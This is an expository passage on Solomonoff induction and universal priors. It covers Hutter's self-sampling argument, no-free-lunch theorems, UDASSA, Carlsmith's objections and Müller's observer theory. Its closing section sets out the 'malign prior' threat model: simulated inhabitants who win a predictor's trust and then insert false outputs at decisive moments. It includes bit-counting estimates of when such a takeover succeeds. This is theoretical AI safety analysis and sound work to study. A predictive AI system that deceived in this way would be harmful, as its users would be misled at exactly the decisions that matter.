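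The arithmetic would be the same if only one universe existed and a random program had produced it. The multiverse adds a picture in which no row is special, but this leaves other choices open. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior also covers computable universes, but under it the likeliest continuation is one that a short, fast algorithm can compute. The number of copies also depends on the reference machine. On a machine that inverts every output bit after the tenth, the same premise favours a change after ten bits. If the multiverse is real, which machine generates it would be a fact about the world, and nobody has suggested how to discover it.

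Hutter gives two reasons for his starting point. First, nobody can refute the universal multiverse if our universe is computable, so it is a safer bet than any particular theory, which new data may contradict. Second, if somebody told us, before we had seen any data, only that the universe is computable, universal self-sampling would seem a reasonable first guess, though Hutter asks who could tell us this and how. This second reason applies the principle of indifference to programs. It has the weakness discussed earlier, that the principle leaves open whether to apply it to inputs or to outputs.

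Computability is also a substantial assumption. Sterkenburg connects it with a "physical Church–Turing thesis", the claim that nature does only what a computer could do, and he repeats the statistician Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the computability restrictions that hamper statisticians. Endless fair coin tosses produce, with probability 1, a sequence that no program prints. The assumption matters less for forecasting, since $M$ predicts well even in an uncomputable world if some computable predictor does. It is much harder to defend as a description of what exists.

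### Putting the observer back

The third premise, that observers see everything, is the strangest, given that Hutter argues at length that a theory must locate the observer. Someone who reads the universe from its first bit already knows where he is. The theory that the universe consists of the binary numbers written in a row would give him perfect forecasts if it were true, and the first few bits he read would refute it if it were false. The proof therefore leaves out the problem of locating the observer, which Hutter's observer program was meant to solve.

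The derivation also supports a different ranking from the one Hutter wants. Suppose theory A has a 20-bit universe program and a 10-bit observer program, while theory B has a 15-bit universe program and an 18-bit observer program. If only universe programs count, B is 32 times as likely as A. But Hutter's selection rule ranks A higher, because its programs total 30 bits and B's total 33.

Still, the counting extends to pairs. Draw a universe program and an observer program independently, each from all programs up to $L$ bits. If the machine stops reading them after $l_q$ and $l_s$ bits, the pair has about

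$$2^{L-l_q} \times 2^{L-l_s} = 2^{2L-(l_q+l_s)}$$

equivalent versions. With $L = 40$, theory A has $2^{20} \times 2^{30} = 2^{50}$ versions and theory B has $2^{25} \times 2^{22} = 2^{47}$, so A is eight times as likely. Since pairs and single programs can imitate each other, the total weight of all the pairs that print some data is within a constant factor of $M$. The predictions then have the same kind of guarantee as before, and the same caveat about relying on the shortest pair.

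This extension fits Hutter's closing list of assumptions, in which the algorithms for both the universe and the observer are chosen at random. But choosing a random observer program differs from choosing a random place. In a universe with $2^{100}$ regions, a random place gives each region a probability of $2^{-100}$. A random program gives a region with a 20-bit description, perhaps the first one in the output, a probability of about $2^{-20}$, which is $2^{80}$ times higher. In an infinite universe, the places cannot all be equally likely, but choosing a random program still gives definite probabilities. The proof contains no argument that observers really are more likely to find themselves in easily described places.

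### Random universes and random people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses an older premise of this kind, *anthropic self-sampling*. As Hutter words it, you are equally likely, before any evidence, to be any of the human observers in our universe. The doomsday argument relies on this premise. Suppose about 100 billion people have lived so far, and humanity is initially as likely to total 200 billion people as 200 trillion. The chance that a randomly chosen person is you is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is right and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. By Bayes' rule, an early end for humanity becomes 1,000 times as probable as a late one.

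Hutter names three advantages of his premise. It samples from all universes and all locations, living or dead. It therefore doesn't require deciding who counts as an observer, whereas the doomsday argument gives different answers depending on whether we include Neanderthals or intelligent machines. It is also completely formal. The two premises are still related, because our data include glimpses of other people, so keeping only the programs that reproduce those data amounts to sampling among reasonable observers.

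Hutter announces a criticism of the doomsday argument in his abstract, but he only compares the premises. We can estimate how a random observer program would affect the argument. If the program contains a person's number in order of birth, an irregular number near 100 billion takes about 47 bits by the recipe used earlier, however many people come later. Even a program that could look up the total number of people would need about 37 bits to pick out such a person. A longer future therefore adds at most about ten bits to the address, and possibly none, so it lowers the program's probability by a factor of at most roughly 1,000. Under anthropic self-sampling the factor has no limit, and with 200 quadrillion people in all it would be a million.

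So the new premise limits how strong the doomsday argument can be, but does not clearly remove it. The estimate also ignores constants that depend on the reference machine, and a margin of ten bits is small compared with them. Hutter still has to choose that machine, although he no longer has to choose a class of observers.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to contradict any proof that one way of predicting is better than another. Hutter discusses David Wolpert and William Macready's version, which concerns algorithms that search for the minimum of a function. Every algorithm that never tries the same point twice needs the same number of trials, averaged over all functions between two finite sets. Hutter calls the theorem a "myth" in practice, because nearly all of those functions are pure noise, whose minimum nobody wants to find.

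There are similar theorems about learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with the example of someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing from the previous days. Every method is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. If all eight histories are equally likely, each method has an expected error rate of 1/2, including the method that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far.

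Hutter also starts from a uniform distribution, but over programs. He describes this as having "piped uniform noise" through a universal machine, whose output is far from uniform. He adds that assuming the world has any effective structure is enough to avoid the No Free Lunch theorem's conclusion. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise cites universal learners as a reason to doubt the theorems' broader message, since a preference for low complexity is enough to learn from data of low complexity.

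For a fixed number of days, however, assuming only that the world is computable doesn't help. Each of the eight oatmeal histories has a program that prints it, so they could all still be equally likely. Over an infinite future this assumption does help, because the computable sequences can be listed, though not by an algorithm, and no distribution gives every item on an infinite list the same probability. Giving every sequence a positive weight is then enough for learning eventually, but not for learning quickly. In Hutter's proof, the particular weights come from the self-sampling assumption.

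Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with Hutter that the uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, but they are more careful about what follows. Wolpert admits that the real world may not be uniform, and asks users of a learning algorithm to prove that the world favours their algorithm. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) supports the same demand with the example of two scientists who choose differently from the same fixed set of learning algorithms. According to the theorems, we have no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

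Sterkenburg and Grünwald warn that a critic who answers Wolpert by proposing a different distribution has to justify that one too. They would rather ask Wolpert to justify his own, and they see little reason to believe that any objective distribution generates the situations in which we learn. This doubt counts against universal self-sampling as much as against the uniform average. Extended to infinite sequences, Wolpert's premise makes the world incomputable with probability one, while Hutter's allows only computable universes. Hutter's comparison of assumed structure with classical logic does not support his particular weights.

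A weaker theorem holds without any distribution. For every method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald count Putnam's diagonal argument as an instance. They also report Gordon Belot's results that every computable predictor has a rival that succeeds wherever the predictor does and in further cases, and an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the predictor fails. $M$ is exempt from these results, as from Putnam's argument, only because it is incomputable.

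Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not conclude that all methods are equally unjustified. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, an explicit set of assumptions about the case at hand, such as a Bayesian's prior. We can then prove that an algorithm does well relative to its model, and argue for the model separately. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing two claims. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that every induction needs the same one, such as the uniformity of nature.

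On this reading, once we replace the shortest program with the weighted sum, Hutter's proof soundly shows that someone who accepts the reference machine and the self-sampling assumption should give simpler continuations more weight. Hutter wants more than this conditional result, and offers a single assumption to support all of science. But an astronomer can defend preferring ellipses to epicycles with what is already known about planets, without any view on how many programs generate the universe.

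## Assigning probability to being a particular observer

Hutter's rule selects the pair of programs with the shortest total length that reproduces one observer's data. It doesn't assign a probability to being that observer rather than another. Two theories apply the universal prior directly to this question. UDASSA, which grew out of discussions on computer engineer Wei Dai's mailing list in the late 1990s, assigns a probability to every momentary state of every observer. Müller's theory, which doesn't assume an objective world, assigns probabilities to an observer's next state, and Müller tries to derive the external world from them.

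### Observer-moments

The programmer Hal Finney briefly states the view in *Summary of UDASSA*. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption". An *observer-moment* is a slice of an observer's consciousness too short for any perceptible change, and Finney treats it as a string of bits. Its *measure* is the probability that the reference machine outputs that string when fed a random program. The self-selection assumption extends Bostrom's self-sampling from people to moments. Under this assumption, you should reason as if your present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with higher-measure moments more likely to be drawn.

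This measure is $m(x)$, the probability in the coding theorem that the output is exactly $x$, rather than $M(x)$. Leuenberger calls it the discrete universal prior. It suits observer-moments because a moment is a complete object, with no next bit to predict.

Many programs output any given moment. The crudest stores the string that encodes the moment and prints it. Finney "strongly" suspects that most of the measure of observers like us comes from two-part programs, in which the first part creates a universe where the observers evolve and the second selects one of them for output. This is the same division as Hutter's $q$ and $s$.

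Suppose a moment takes a trillion bits to write out, and half of them record chance events that no law predicts. The program that lists every bit is a trillion bits long. The two-part program must still contain the 500 billion chance bits, but if the laws, the coordinates and the decoder together take ten million bits, it is almost 500 billion bits shorter. Its weight is larger by a factor of about $2^{500{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. If the moment were pure noise, the two-part program would have no advantage.

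UDASSA differs from Hutter's approach in several ways. Hutter selects one best pair, while UDASSA adds up the weights of all programs that output the string, so exact copies of an observer increase the measure. Hutter's data are everything an observer has recorded, in order, whereas an observer-moment contains the past only as present memory. Hutter also takes the observer's data as given and assumes an objective world, while Finney assumes only that information objects exist, including integers, programs, universes and observers. Finally, UDASSA draws a moment at random, whereas universal self-sampling draws a universe.

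Finney's rule that you are more likely to be a high-measure object seems to imply that you might be a table or the number 3. He replies that we should compare only objects similar to ourselves in nature and complexity. This is sensible, but it requires choosing a reference class, which Hutter's version had avoided.

### Why a larger population gains nothing by its size

Two standard rules for reasoning about one's own position disagree about how the number of observers in a world affects its probability. Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption* treats you as a random member of the observers who actually exist. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you reason as if you were drawn from all possible observers, so a world with twice as many observers in your situation becomes twice as likely.

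Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher illustrates a consequence of self-indication. Physicists have two equally simple theories that fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies a trillion times as many observers. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because self-indication already makes the second theory a trillion times as likely as the first.

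UDASSA does not support the philosopher. Let the laws take $L$ bits under either theory, and let the program that finds observers with your experience take $e$ bits. If the first universe contains one such observer, the weight is $2^{-(L+e)}$. If the second contains $N$ of them, a program also needs about $\log_2 N$ bits to single one out, which is 40 bits for a trillion. The total weight of all $N$ is

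$$N \times 2^{-(L+e+\log_2 N)} = 2^{-(L+e)}.$$

The extra bits cancel the extra observers, and the physicists should run their experiment.

This calculation assumes that the program can first count the observers, so that it knows how many digits to read. If it can't, each number has to mark its own end. In one simple code of this kind, the number 1 takes one bit, 2 and 3 take three bits each, 4 to 7 take five bits each, and so on. A lone observer then has a weight of 1/2, and the total for a growing population is

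$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac28 + \tfrac4{32} + \dots = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots,$$

which never exceeds 1. A trillion observers beat a single one by less than two to one, and so would infinitely many. Here UDASSA has a real advantage. Self-indication becomes certain of an infinite world as soon as one is possible, and then cannot divide the probability equally among its inhabitants.

A program might also locate an observer by coordinates, without recognizing observers. The total weight of a world's observers then depends on their density. Doubling the size of a universe at constant density doubles the number of observers but adds one bit to each address, which halves each observer's weight, so the total stays the same. If the number of observers doubles within the same space, the total doubles, because the addresses stay the same length. The table compares the relative weights of three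 worlds with equally short laws, and its last column assumes that all three have the same volume.

| World | Self-indication | Self-sampling among all observers | UDASSA, numbering all observers | UDASSA, using coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observer, with your experience | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 observers, all with your experience | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 observers, one with your experience | 1 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 |

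UDASSA can therefore agree with either standard rule. If the two populous worlds also have a thousand times the volume, the last column changes to 1, 1 and 1/1,000, and locating observers by coordinates gives the same answers as numbering them.

Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, uses a rule based on a proposal by Dai. Each universe contributes to an observer-moment's measure the universe's own measure multiplied by the fraction of its resources that the moment takes up. Finney predicts from this rule, among other things, that there are not vastly more aliens than humans, that the future will not contain vastly more people than are alive today, and that the universe is not much bigger than human beings need.

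The last of these predictions seems to be a problem for UDASSA. Specifying three coordinates in a universe one galaxy across, about $10^{21}$ metres, would take about 59 fewer bits than in the visible universe. If its laws were equally short, we would be about $6 \times 10^{17}$ times as likely to find ourselves there. Finney can reply that 59 bits is very little, and that a small universe with stars and planets might need a longer program, for example to define its edge. That may be true, but then whether the observed size of the universe counts against UDASSA depends on a few dozen bits in an unknown program.

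The prediction about future people is a doomsday argument, and its strength again depends on how the extraction program numbers people.

### Carlsmith's objections

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, is open to the universal prior as a prior but doubts that it helps much with questions about observers. He first questions whether the shortest programs would have two parts. They might not build a world in the machine's memory at all, and even if they do, the input might not divide neatly into one string for the world and another for the extraction. Finney compares his program with one that stores the whole experience, but there may be many other ways to compress an experience. A program could also use the same bits twice. For example, the extraction part could be "read the first 329 bits of the laws as coordinates". That instruction is much shorter than 329 bits, so an observer who happened to live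 at those coordinates would have far more measure than the neighbours.

A defender might argue that we really are observers in a world and that Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, so the shortest programs must contain the world. Carlsmith thinks this comes close to begging the question, because it assumes both our situation and the reliability of the method. The convergence theorem gives him some support, since it guarantees only good predictions, and a program containing nothing recognizable as a world might make the same ones. Still, the measure of an observer-moment has a definite value on a given machine whether or not any program splits into a part that describes the world and a part that locates the observer. The split is necessary only for working out what UDASSA implies, but every calculation above depends on it.

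Next, he grants the split but objects that UDASSA then makes you more likely to be an observer with a shorter address, even if all the observers have identical experiences. Suppose a million such people are in rooms numbered from 1 to a million, and an extraction program picks a room by its number. In the code described above, room 1 takes one bit and room 10 takes seven, so each person should think they are 64 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

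A bet shows how strange this is. Suppose there are only rooms 1 and 2, which take one bit and three bits to specify, with one person in each. Each person assigns 80 per cent probability to being in room 1. Each is offered a bet that pays \$30 if they are in room 1 and loses \$70 if they are in room 2. Both accept because the expected gain is \$10, but together they always lose \$40. Carlsmith sees no difference between the occupants that could justify such confidence, since both are equally real.

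Defenders can say that some inequality is unavoidable in an infinite world, and that room numbers exaggerate the effect because short addresses are scarce and most people at ordinary coordinates have roughly similar measure. But a few people with very short addresses could hold most of the total, as the occupant of room 1 holds about half of it, and UDASSA then implies that we should expect to be among them. Making the inequality milder creates another problem. If every number up to a trillion takes 40 bits, even in a world with one observer, then a world with a trillion observers gets a trillion times the weight, which brings back the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

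Carlsmith's third complaint is that nobody knows what the shortest extraction programs are. Suppose a fair coin toss puts one person in room 0 if it lands heads, and two people with the same experience in rooms 0 and 1 if it lands tails. If the program names a room, each of the three possible positions takes one digit, so the probability of heads is 1/3, which agrees with self-indication. If the program instead picks at random from the people present, each person in the tails world needs an extra random bit, so the probability of heads is 1/2, which agrees with self-sampling. UDASSA gives either answer, or one in between, depending on details of the reference machine that nobody has worked out.

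Carlsmith then complicates the case with prime-numbered rooms, hats of increasing size and pigeons singing ever less popular songs, any of which might supply the shortest description of one of the people. We could admit our ignorance and assign equal probability to being each person in the same world. Carlsmith replies that this is guesswork about what the prior implies. A rough Bayesian calculation after a medical test has the same structure as the full calculation, but he finds no such relation here.

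He is also puzzled that we are observers at all. A program that reports on a low-numbered quark could use only the vocabulary of physics, but one that extracts a human experience seems to need complicated concepts such as "observer". He isn't sure this is a separate objection, because other theories also assume that we are observers. The complaint about unknown programs seems to me the most damaging of the three, because even a reader who accepts the rest of UDASSA can't apply it to a real case with any confidence.

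### Why Dai gave up the view

Dai later rejected UDASSA. One difficulty he raised is that it gives no probabilities for what happens next. Suppose someone copies you at noon and then copies the copy at one o'clock, leaving three people. You might put the probability of remaining the original at 1/2, because the first copying gave you an even chance and the second did not involve the original, or at 1/3, because there are three people. UDASSA assigns a measure to each of the three later moments but does not connect them to your moment before noon. A consistent supporter has to say there is no fact about which of them you will become, and make decisions from the measures alone.

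Dai also considers a simulated mind on a computer two atoms thick. Supporters of UDASSA like this case because an address can point to either layer, so splitting the computer into two thinner ones leaves the total measure unchanged, and they need not identify the instant at which one mind becomes two. But this also means that a mind on the thick computer has twice the measure of a mind on a thin one. Dai imagines the simulation's keeper offering the mind a choice between moving to a computer one atom thick and a coin toss that ends the simulation on tails. Both options halve the mind's expected measure, so under UDASSA it should be indifferent between them, though hardly anyone would be.

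One reply is that the extraction program could find the computer at an early date and then follow it, instead of pointing to its atoms. Following the computer is just as easy if it gets thinner. The program would need another bit only if the computer split, to specify which half to follow, and the two halves together would keep the original measure. This removes the odd result if following takes a shorter program than pointing, which again depends on programs we don't know.

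Dai also wavered over whether measure is how much each observer-moment exists or only how much he cares about it. On the second reading, he can avoid the trouble with thin computers, since a person's concerns don't have to be as simple as possible. But then the universal prior loses its special authority. Carlsmith adds that caring less about people because their room numbers are long would resemble a prejudice.

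Finney lists two older problems, both of which he credits to Dai. The first is that the universal prior gives probability zero to a universe containing a device that answers every halting question, yet we can't be certain that no such device exists. The difficulty is smaller for observer-moments than for universes. Suppose an observer remembers the device's correct answers about a million listed programs. To reproduce these answers, a program needs only the number of listed programs that halt, which takes 20 bits. It runs all million in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. So a memory of a working device takes very few bits to specify, even though no program could print the device's answers forever.

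The other problem is that a many-worlds universe splits at every quantum event, so each observer occupies a tiny part of it and has almost no measure. Finney concludes that most of our measure may come from universes with a single history, in which a short pseudorandom generator produces the apparent chance. History would then be fixed from the start, and he remarks that a multiverse theory would have refuted many worlds. Nobody has found such a generator, so this conclusion is too strong. True chance adds as many bits to the description of a single history as to the address of a branch.

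### Müller's postulate

Müller makes the question that UDASSA leaves open, what an observer will see next, the starting point of *Law without law*, which appeared in its journal version in 2020. His *observer state* is a finite binary string that contains everything in the observer's memory and senses at one moment, whether or not the observer is conscious of it. The observer gains one bit at a time. The central postulate is that an observer in state $x$ moves to $x0$ or $x1$ with the chances

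$$\mathbf{P}(0 \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{P}(1 \mid x),$$

where $\mathbf{P}$ is the rescaled universal prior, written $M'$ earlier.

These are objective chances, which do not depend on what anybody believes. In Müller's example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a large chance of entering a state in which it experiences falling, even if it is too stupid to hold beliefs. The chances depend only on the observer's present state, and the postulate does not refer to an external world, laws of nature or a clock.

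*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) also applies conditional probability to copying, using $M(y \mid x)$ for the chance that a person in state $x$ ends up as the copy whose future observations are $y$. If the copies will observe strings of the same length that have no algorithmic relation to $x$, the person is about equally likely to become each one. This roughly agrees, in some special cases, with the philosopher Adam Elga's *principle of indifference*, under which people who can't tell two positions apart should consider them equally likely. If one copy's future observations continue a pattern from the shared past, the person is more likely to become that copy.

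Each universal machine still gives a different $\mathbf{P}$. Finney found this troubling, because one machine can make a coin more likely to land heads and another can make tails more likely, and he hoped someone would find an obviously correct machine. Müller instead lets us choose any machine, as long as we keep to it, and his theory predicts only what all machines agree on. He compares this to the step from Newton to quantum mechanics, where physicists gave up definite outcomes and kept probabilities. His theory also gives up definite probabilities and keeps a set of them. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in the encoding of observer states leaves this set unchanged.

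Any finite record is compatible with machines that make opposite predictions about the next bit, such as the ordinary machine and one that starts inverting bits after the first trillion. So the only predictions common to all machines are about the long run.

### How an external world emerges

In a simple version of the argument, Müller proves that regularities in an observer's past tend to last. If a property of observer states has held at every step so far, the chance that it holds at the next step approaches 1 as the steps accumulate. This applies to any property that a program can check and that can always continue, such as having at least 90 per cent 1s.

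His main theorem concerns probabilistic laws. Let $\mu$ be any computable probability distribution over sequences. Then, with probability at least

$$2^{-K(\mu)},$$

the observer's chances $\mathbf{P}(b \mid x_1 \dots x_n)$ converge to $\mu(b \mid x_1 \dots x_n)$ for both values of the next bit $b$.

The proof uses Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which implies that $\mathbf{P}$ converges to $\mu$ on a set of sequences that has probability 1 under $\mu$. The universal prior also dominates $\mu$, so $\mathbf{P}$ gives any set of sequences at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The set on which $\mathbf{P}$ converges to $\mu$ therefore has probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ under $\mathbf{P}$.

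Once the chances have converged, the observer can use the shortest program for $\mu$ to predict. That program starts a computation in a simple state, reads random bits as it runs, and from time to time outputs the observer's next bit. Müller identifies this computation with what the observer would call the external world. An observer who works backwards through it finds simpler and simpler states and eventually reaches the initial one, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. A Turing machine's tapes need not appear in this world, because the same computation has many equivalent descriptions.

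The theorem is correct, but it supports less than this picture suggests. It guarantees a 20-bit law a probability of about one in a million, and it guarantees 20,000-bit laws of physics only $2^{-20{,}000}$. These lower bounds need not add up to 1. Müller says he doesn't know whether the chances converge to *some* computable law with probability 1, and he assumes for the rest of the paper that they do. The simplest laws are also very dull, since an endless run of 0s has a far shorter program than any world with stars. An observer's rich memories rule out the endless 0s, but the theory then takes those memories as given instead of explaining them.

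Müller's computation corresponds to Hutter's universe program, and a *locator function*, which reads the observer's state off the computation, corresponds to the observer program. But Müller reasons in the opposite direction. Hutter starts from an objective world and selects the shortest pair of programs. In Müller's approach, all programs contribute to the chances at every step, and the external world is a summary that becomes accurate as the observer's record grows. Hutter also treats program length as a standard by which scientists judge theories, whereas for Müller the prior determines what happens to the observer.

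### Other observers and probabilistic zombies

A theory that starts from one observer's state has to explain why different observers seem to share a world. Suppose Alice lives in a computable world of the kind just described and meets Bob. Her world implies probabilities for what will happen to the Bob she sees, which Müller calls $\mathbf{P}_{\text{3rd}}$. By the postulate, Bob's own chances are $\mathbf{P}_{\text{1st}}$, the universal prior conditional on his state. Even if Alice is almost certain that she will see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, it does not immediately follow that Bob is likely to see it.

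Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities converge as Bob's record grows, with probability 1 according to $\mathbf{P}_{\text{3rd}}$. This is Solomonoff's theorem with Alice's world as the source of Bob's data. The result requires Bob to keep acquiring bits forever and never forget any.

While Bob's state is still simple, the two can differ widely, and Müller then calls the Bob whom Alice sees a *probabilistic zombie*. Suppose a program for Alice's world and Bob's place in it takes 20,000 bits, while Bob's state can be described in 500. A program of perhaps 520 bits can print that state and continue with 0s, and it gets about $2^{19{,}480}$ times as much weight as the program for Alice's world. Bob's own future will therefore probably leave Alice's world, although the Bob she sees goes on behaving normally. Later he may have a million bits of experience, half of which the laws of her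 world explain. Storing them directly takes a million bits, while a program for her world takes only 520,000, which is the original 20,000 plus the 500,000 that the laws leave unexplained. The program for her world then has far more weight, so Bob's own future will probably follow her world too.

Müller presents this quantitative condition as a reasonable conjecture, without proof. The name is also slightly misleading. He means that what Alice sees happen to Bob is a poor guide to what Bob is likely to experience. He doesn't claim that she meets someone without an inner life, since every string is an observer state.

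Müller applies the idea to *Boltzmann brains*, brains with false memories that random motions of particles would occasionally form in a large enough universe. He supposes that $10^{90}$ of them share Bob's exact state, against one Bob on a planet. If probability depended on the number of copies, Bob would almost certainly have a bizarre experience next. But a program that scans the universe for brain states at random has only a minute chance of finding Bob's, and a program that searches for Bob's state in particular has to contain all of it. A program that follows the laws to the planet avoids both problems. So Bob should expect an ordinary future, and Müller concludes that cosmologists can't reject a theory for implying too many Boltzmann brains. The argument uses the conjecture about zombies, but the comparison of programs is plausible without it, and a supporter of UDASSA could make the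 same comparison.

The two theories disagree about simulations. In Finney's, every additional copy of an observer adds measure. Müller argues that running a *closed simulation*, one that takes in no information from outside, makes no difference to anyone, because the simulated observer's chances depend on which programs exist as mathematical objects, and those exist whether or not somebody runs them. He concludes that even a closed simulation of torture is ethically unproblematic, while a simulation that interacts with the outside world can do real harm. His postulate is weak support for such a strong conclusion, since its tested consequences are, at best, the ones it shares with ordinary physics.

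### Subjective immortality

Suppose a meteorite has a 99 per cent chance of killing Bob in Alice's world. On branches where he dies, the locator function returns no further states for him, so the probabilities for his next state add up to less than 1. They form a semimeasure, as do the output probabilities of a program that may stop printing. Under the postulate, however, every observer state has a successor, so Müller infers that Bob's experience continues whatever Alice sees. If Bob's chance of surviving in her world is small enough, other programs mostly determine the probabilities for his next state, and her world loses its relevance for him.

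This *subjective immortality* follows directly from a postulate that no observer state is the last, so it is not independent evidence about death. Someone who finds it incredible can reasonably take it as a reason to reject the postulate. Müller does not claim to know what Bob would experience. In the current theory, observer states only get longer, so Bob would keep all his memories, but Müller thinks this is probably an artefact. Real observers forget, and he would prefer a version in which the next state can contain less information than the present one, but he has not found a satisfactory definition of the chances for it. He speculates that the meteorite might erase most of Bob's memory, after which Bob would start again from a nearly empty state.

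In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), Müller repeats that the model built on growing bit strings needs improvement. He argues informally from more general postulates and hopes these arguments will guide proofs in a better model. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), a commentary on his work, was later revised because its first version overstated the theory in several places. It now calls the theory an active research programme.

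## Hypotheses that contain reasoning beings

Some programs in the universal prior generate whole universes, and some of those universes may have inhabitants clever enough to understand the prior. In the 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could take control of the prior's predictions. They would make their universe print somebody else's data correctly for a long time, so that their program kept its weight while others lost theirs. They would then print something false at a moment that mattered to them. People call the prior *malign* if programs like this hold much of its weight.

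Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) summarizes the argument in detail. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate on LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to April 2025 and was last edited in February 2026.

### A detour can be the shortest route

Xu invents a programming language in which you must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times, so a 1,000-letter program takes 10,000 letters. But the language keeps Python's exec command, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python. Typing exec takes 40 letters, so the same program can be written in 1,040, plus punctuation. The shortest program for almost any task therefore uses exec to run ordinary Python, whatever safety features the invented language has.

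A universe could serve as the second language. Suppose we want to predict what someone will type next. One program simulates our universe and reads off the keystrokes. Another simulates a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and reads off what they write in a particular place.

Xu gives an example of such a place in our own universe. A program could simulate our history and, from the year 2100, print one bit every hour, 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon could control its output. The rule is long, so the program has very little weight. People who wanted influence would look for the shortest rules whose output they could control, and could use many of them at once.

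### Counting the bits

The ordinary program for our data costs Length($q$) + Length($s$), for our universe program and the observer program that finds our data in its output. The detour costs

$$\text{Length}(q') + c + w + t,$$

where $q'$ generates the other universe and $c$ is the length of the rule for reading its output. The last two terms are the price of the inhabitants' choices. If one such civilization in a million makes the attempt, $w$ is 20 bits. If they give our data a share $2^{-t}$ of their effort, that costs another $t$ bits.

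Suppose they chose whom to imitate by giving every program its usual weight. They would pick our data with a probability of about $2^{-(\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s))}$, and the detour would gain nothing. However, most of the places where a program could read data are in dust clouds or inside stars, and nobody bases decisions on those data. The inhabitants can skip them. If the data worth influencing have only a fraction $2^{-g}$ of the total weight, our share rises by a factor of $2^g$, so $t$ = Length($q$) + Length($s$) − $g$. The length of the ordinary program then cancels, and the detour gets more weight than the ordinary program if

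$$\text{Length}(q') + c + w < g.$$

For the left-hand side, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu starts with the 6-byte version and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule such as "read this cell every so many ticks", for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. His full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

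The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. As evidence, Xu cites a ten-cell pattern that can grow forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game, but neither is close to intelligent life. A large pseudorandom starting pattern would be more likely to produce it and might add few bits. The 6-byte figure also comes from a language that happens to suit the game. On a machine where the game takes 96 bytes, the total rises by 720 bits, unless some other habitable universe is simpler there.

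Xu also estimates part of the gain. The inhabitants need only care about predictors whose reference machine gives their universe a short program, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion of predictors, and about important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand of decisions. Together these factors save 30 to 40 bits. The Game of Life and the decision to try take 148 bits, so these factors alone would not make up for the detour.

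The rest has to come from the observer's address, which consists of 329 bits for a place and time plus a decoder of unknown length $D$. Suppose our universe ever contains $2^{60}$ sets of data worth influencing. Choosing one of them takes 60 bits, and beings who understand our computers can work out the decoding. The gain is then at least 269 + $D$ bits. Even if $D$ is zero, the detour beats the ordinary program by 121 bits, or odds of $2^{121}$ to 1. At the top of Xu's range, the other universe takes 8,000 bits, and the detour beats the ordinary program only if $D$ exceeds 7,751 bits.

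Xu also points out that the data behind an important decision contain at least a million bytes, far more than a 1,000-byte description of a universe. This adds little to the argument, because the ordinary program has to account for the same million bytes.

Cole Wyeth makes nearly the same comparison in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), weighing the physics of the other universe against the pointer to our planet and its predictor. He had earlier rejected the argument on the grounds that if the prior gives substantial weight to a simulation, so should we. He changed his mind because the prior does not build in the fact that its user is part of the world. It gives data from a thinking being's sensors no more weight than data from a dust cloud, so it penalizes a hypothesis for the extra information needed to specify the thinking being. We would not apply that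 penalty, because we know that anything making inferences about our universe is inside it.

### Could the inhabitants find the output?

Michael Cohen wrote the most detailed reply, *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). He argues that the inhabitants could not deliberately steer the machine's output. A monotone machine never reads its own output, so beings who live on its work tape could discover all their laws of physics without learning anything about what it prints. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one prints a 0. In his example, a small machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, so its inhabitants face $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

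Christiano answered in the discussion below Cohen's post that the ordinary program faces the same uncertainty. Swapping 0s and 1s halves the weight of both programs, so their ratio doesn't change. The inhabitants only have to control the output of some rule simpler than "read the magnetization of this piece of this hard drive on that moving planet", and they can do this without knowing how their universe's output works. They could write their message in the highest-energy events in their universe or in star-sized clumps of matter. If they guess wrong about a rule, the program with that rule prints nonsense and loses its weight, but the other programs aren't affected.

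This seems a good answer to the general impossibility claim. A hard drive on Earth is an obscure place to read from, and beings trying to be conspicuous should be able to find a less obscure one. However, the simplest rules start reading at time zero, before any life exists, and a late starting time may take many bits to specify. Xu replies that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, and that the ordinary program also has to specify when our data begin.

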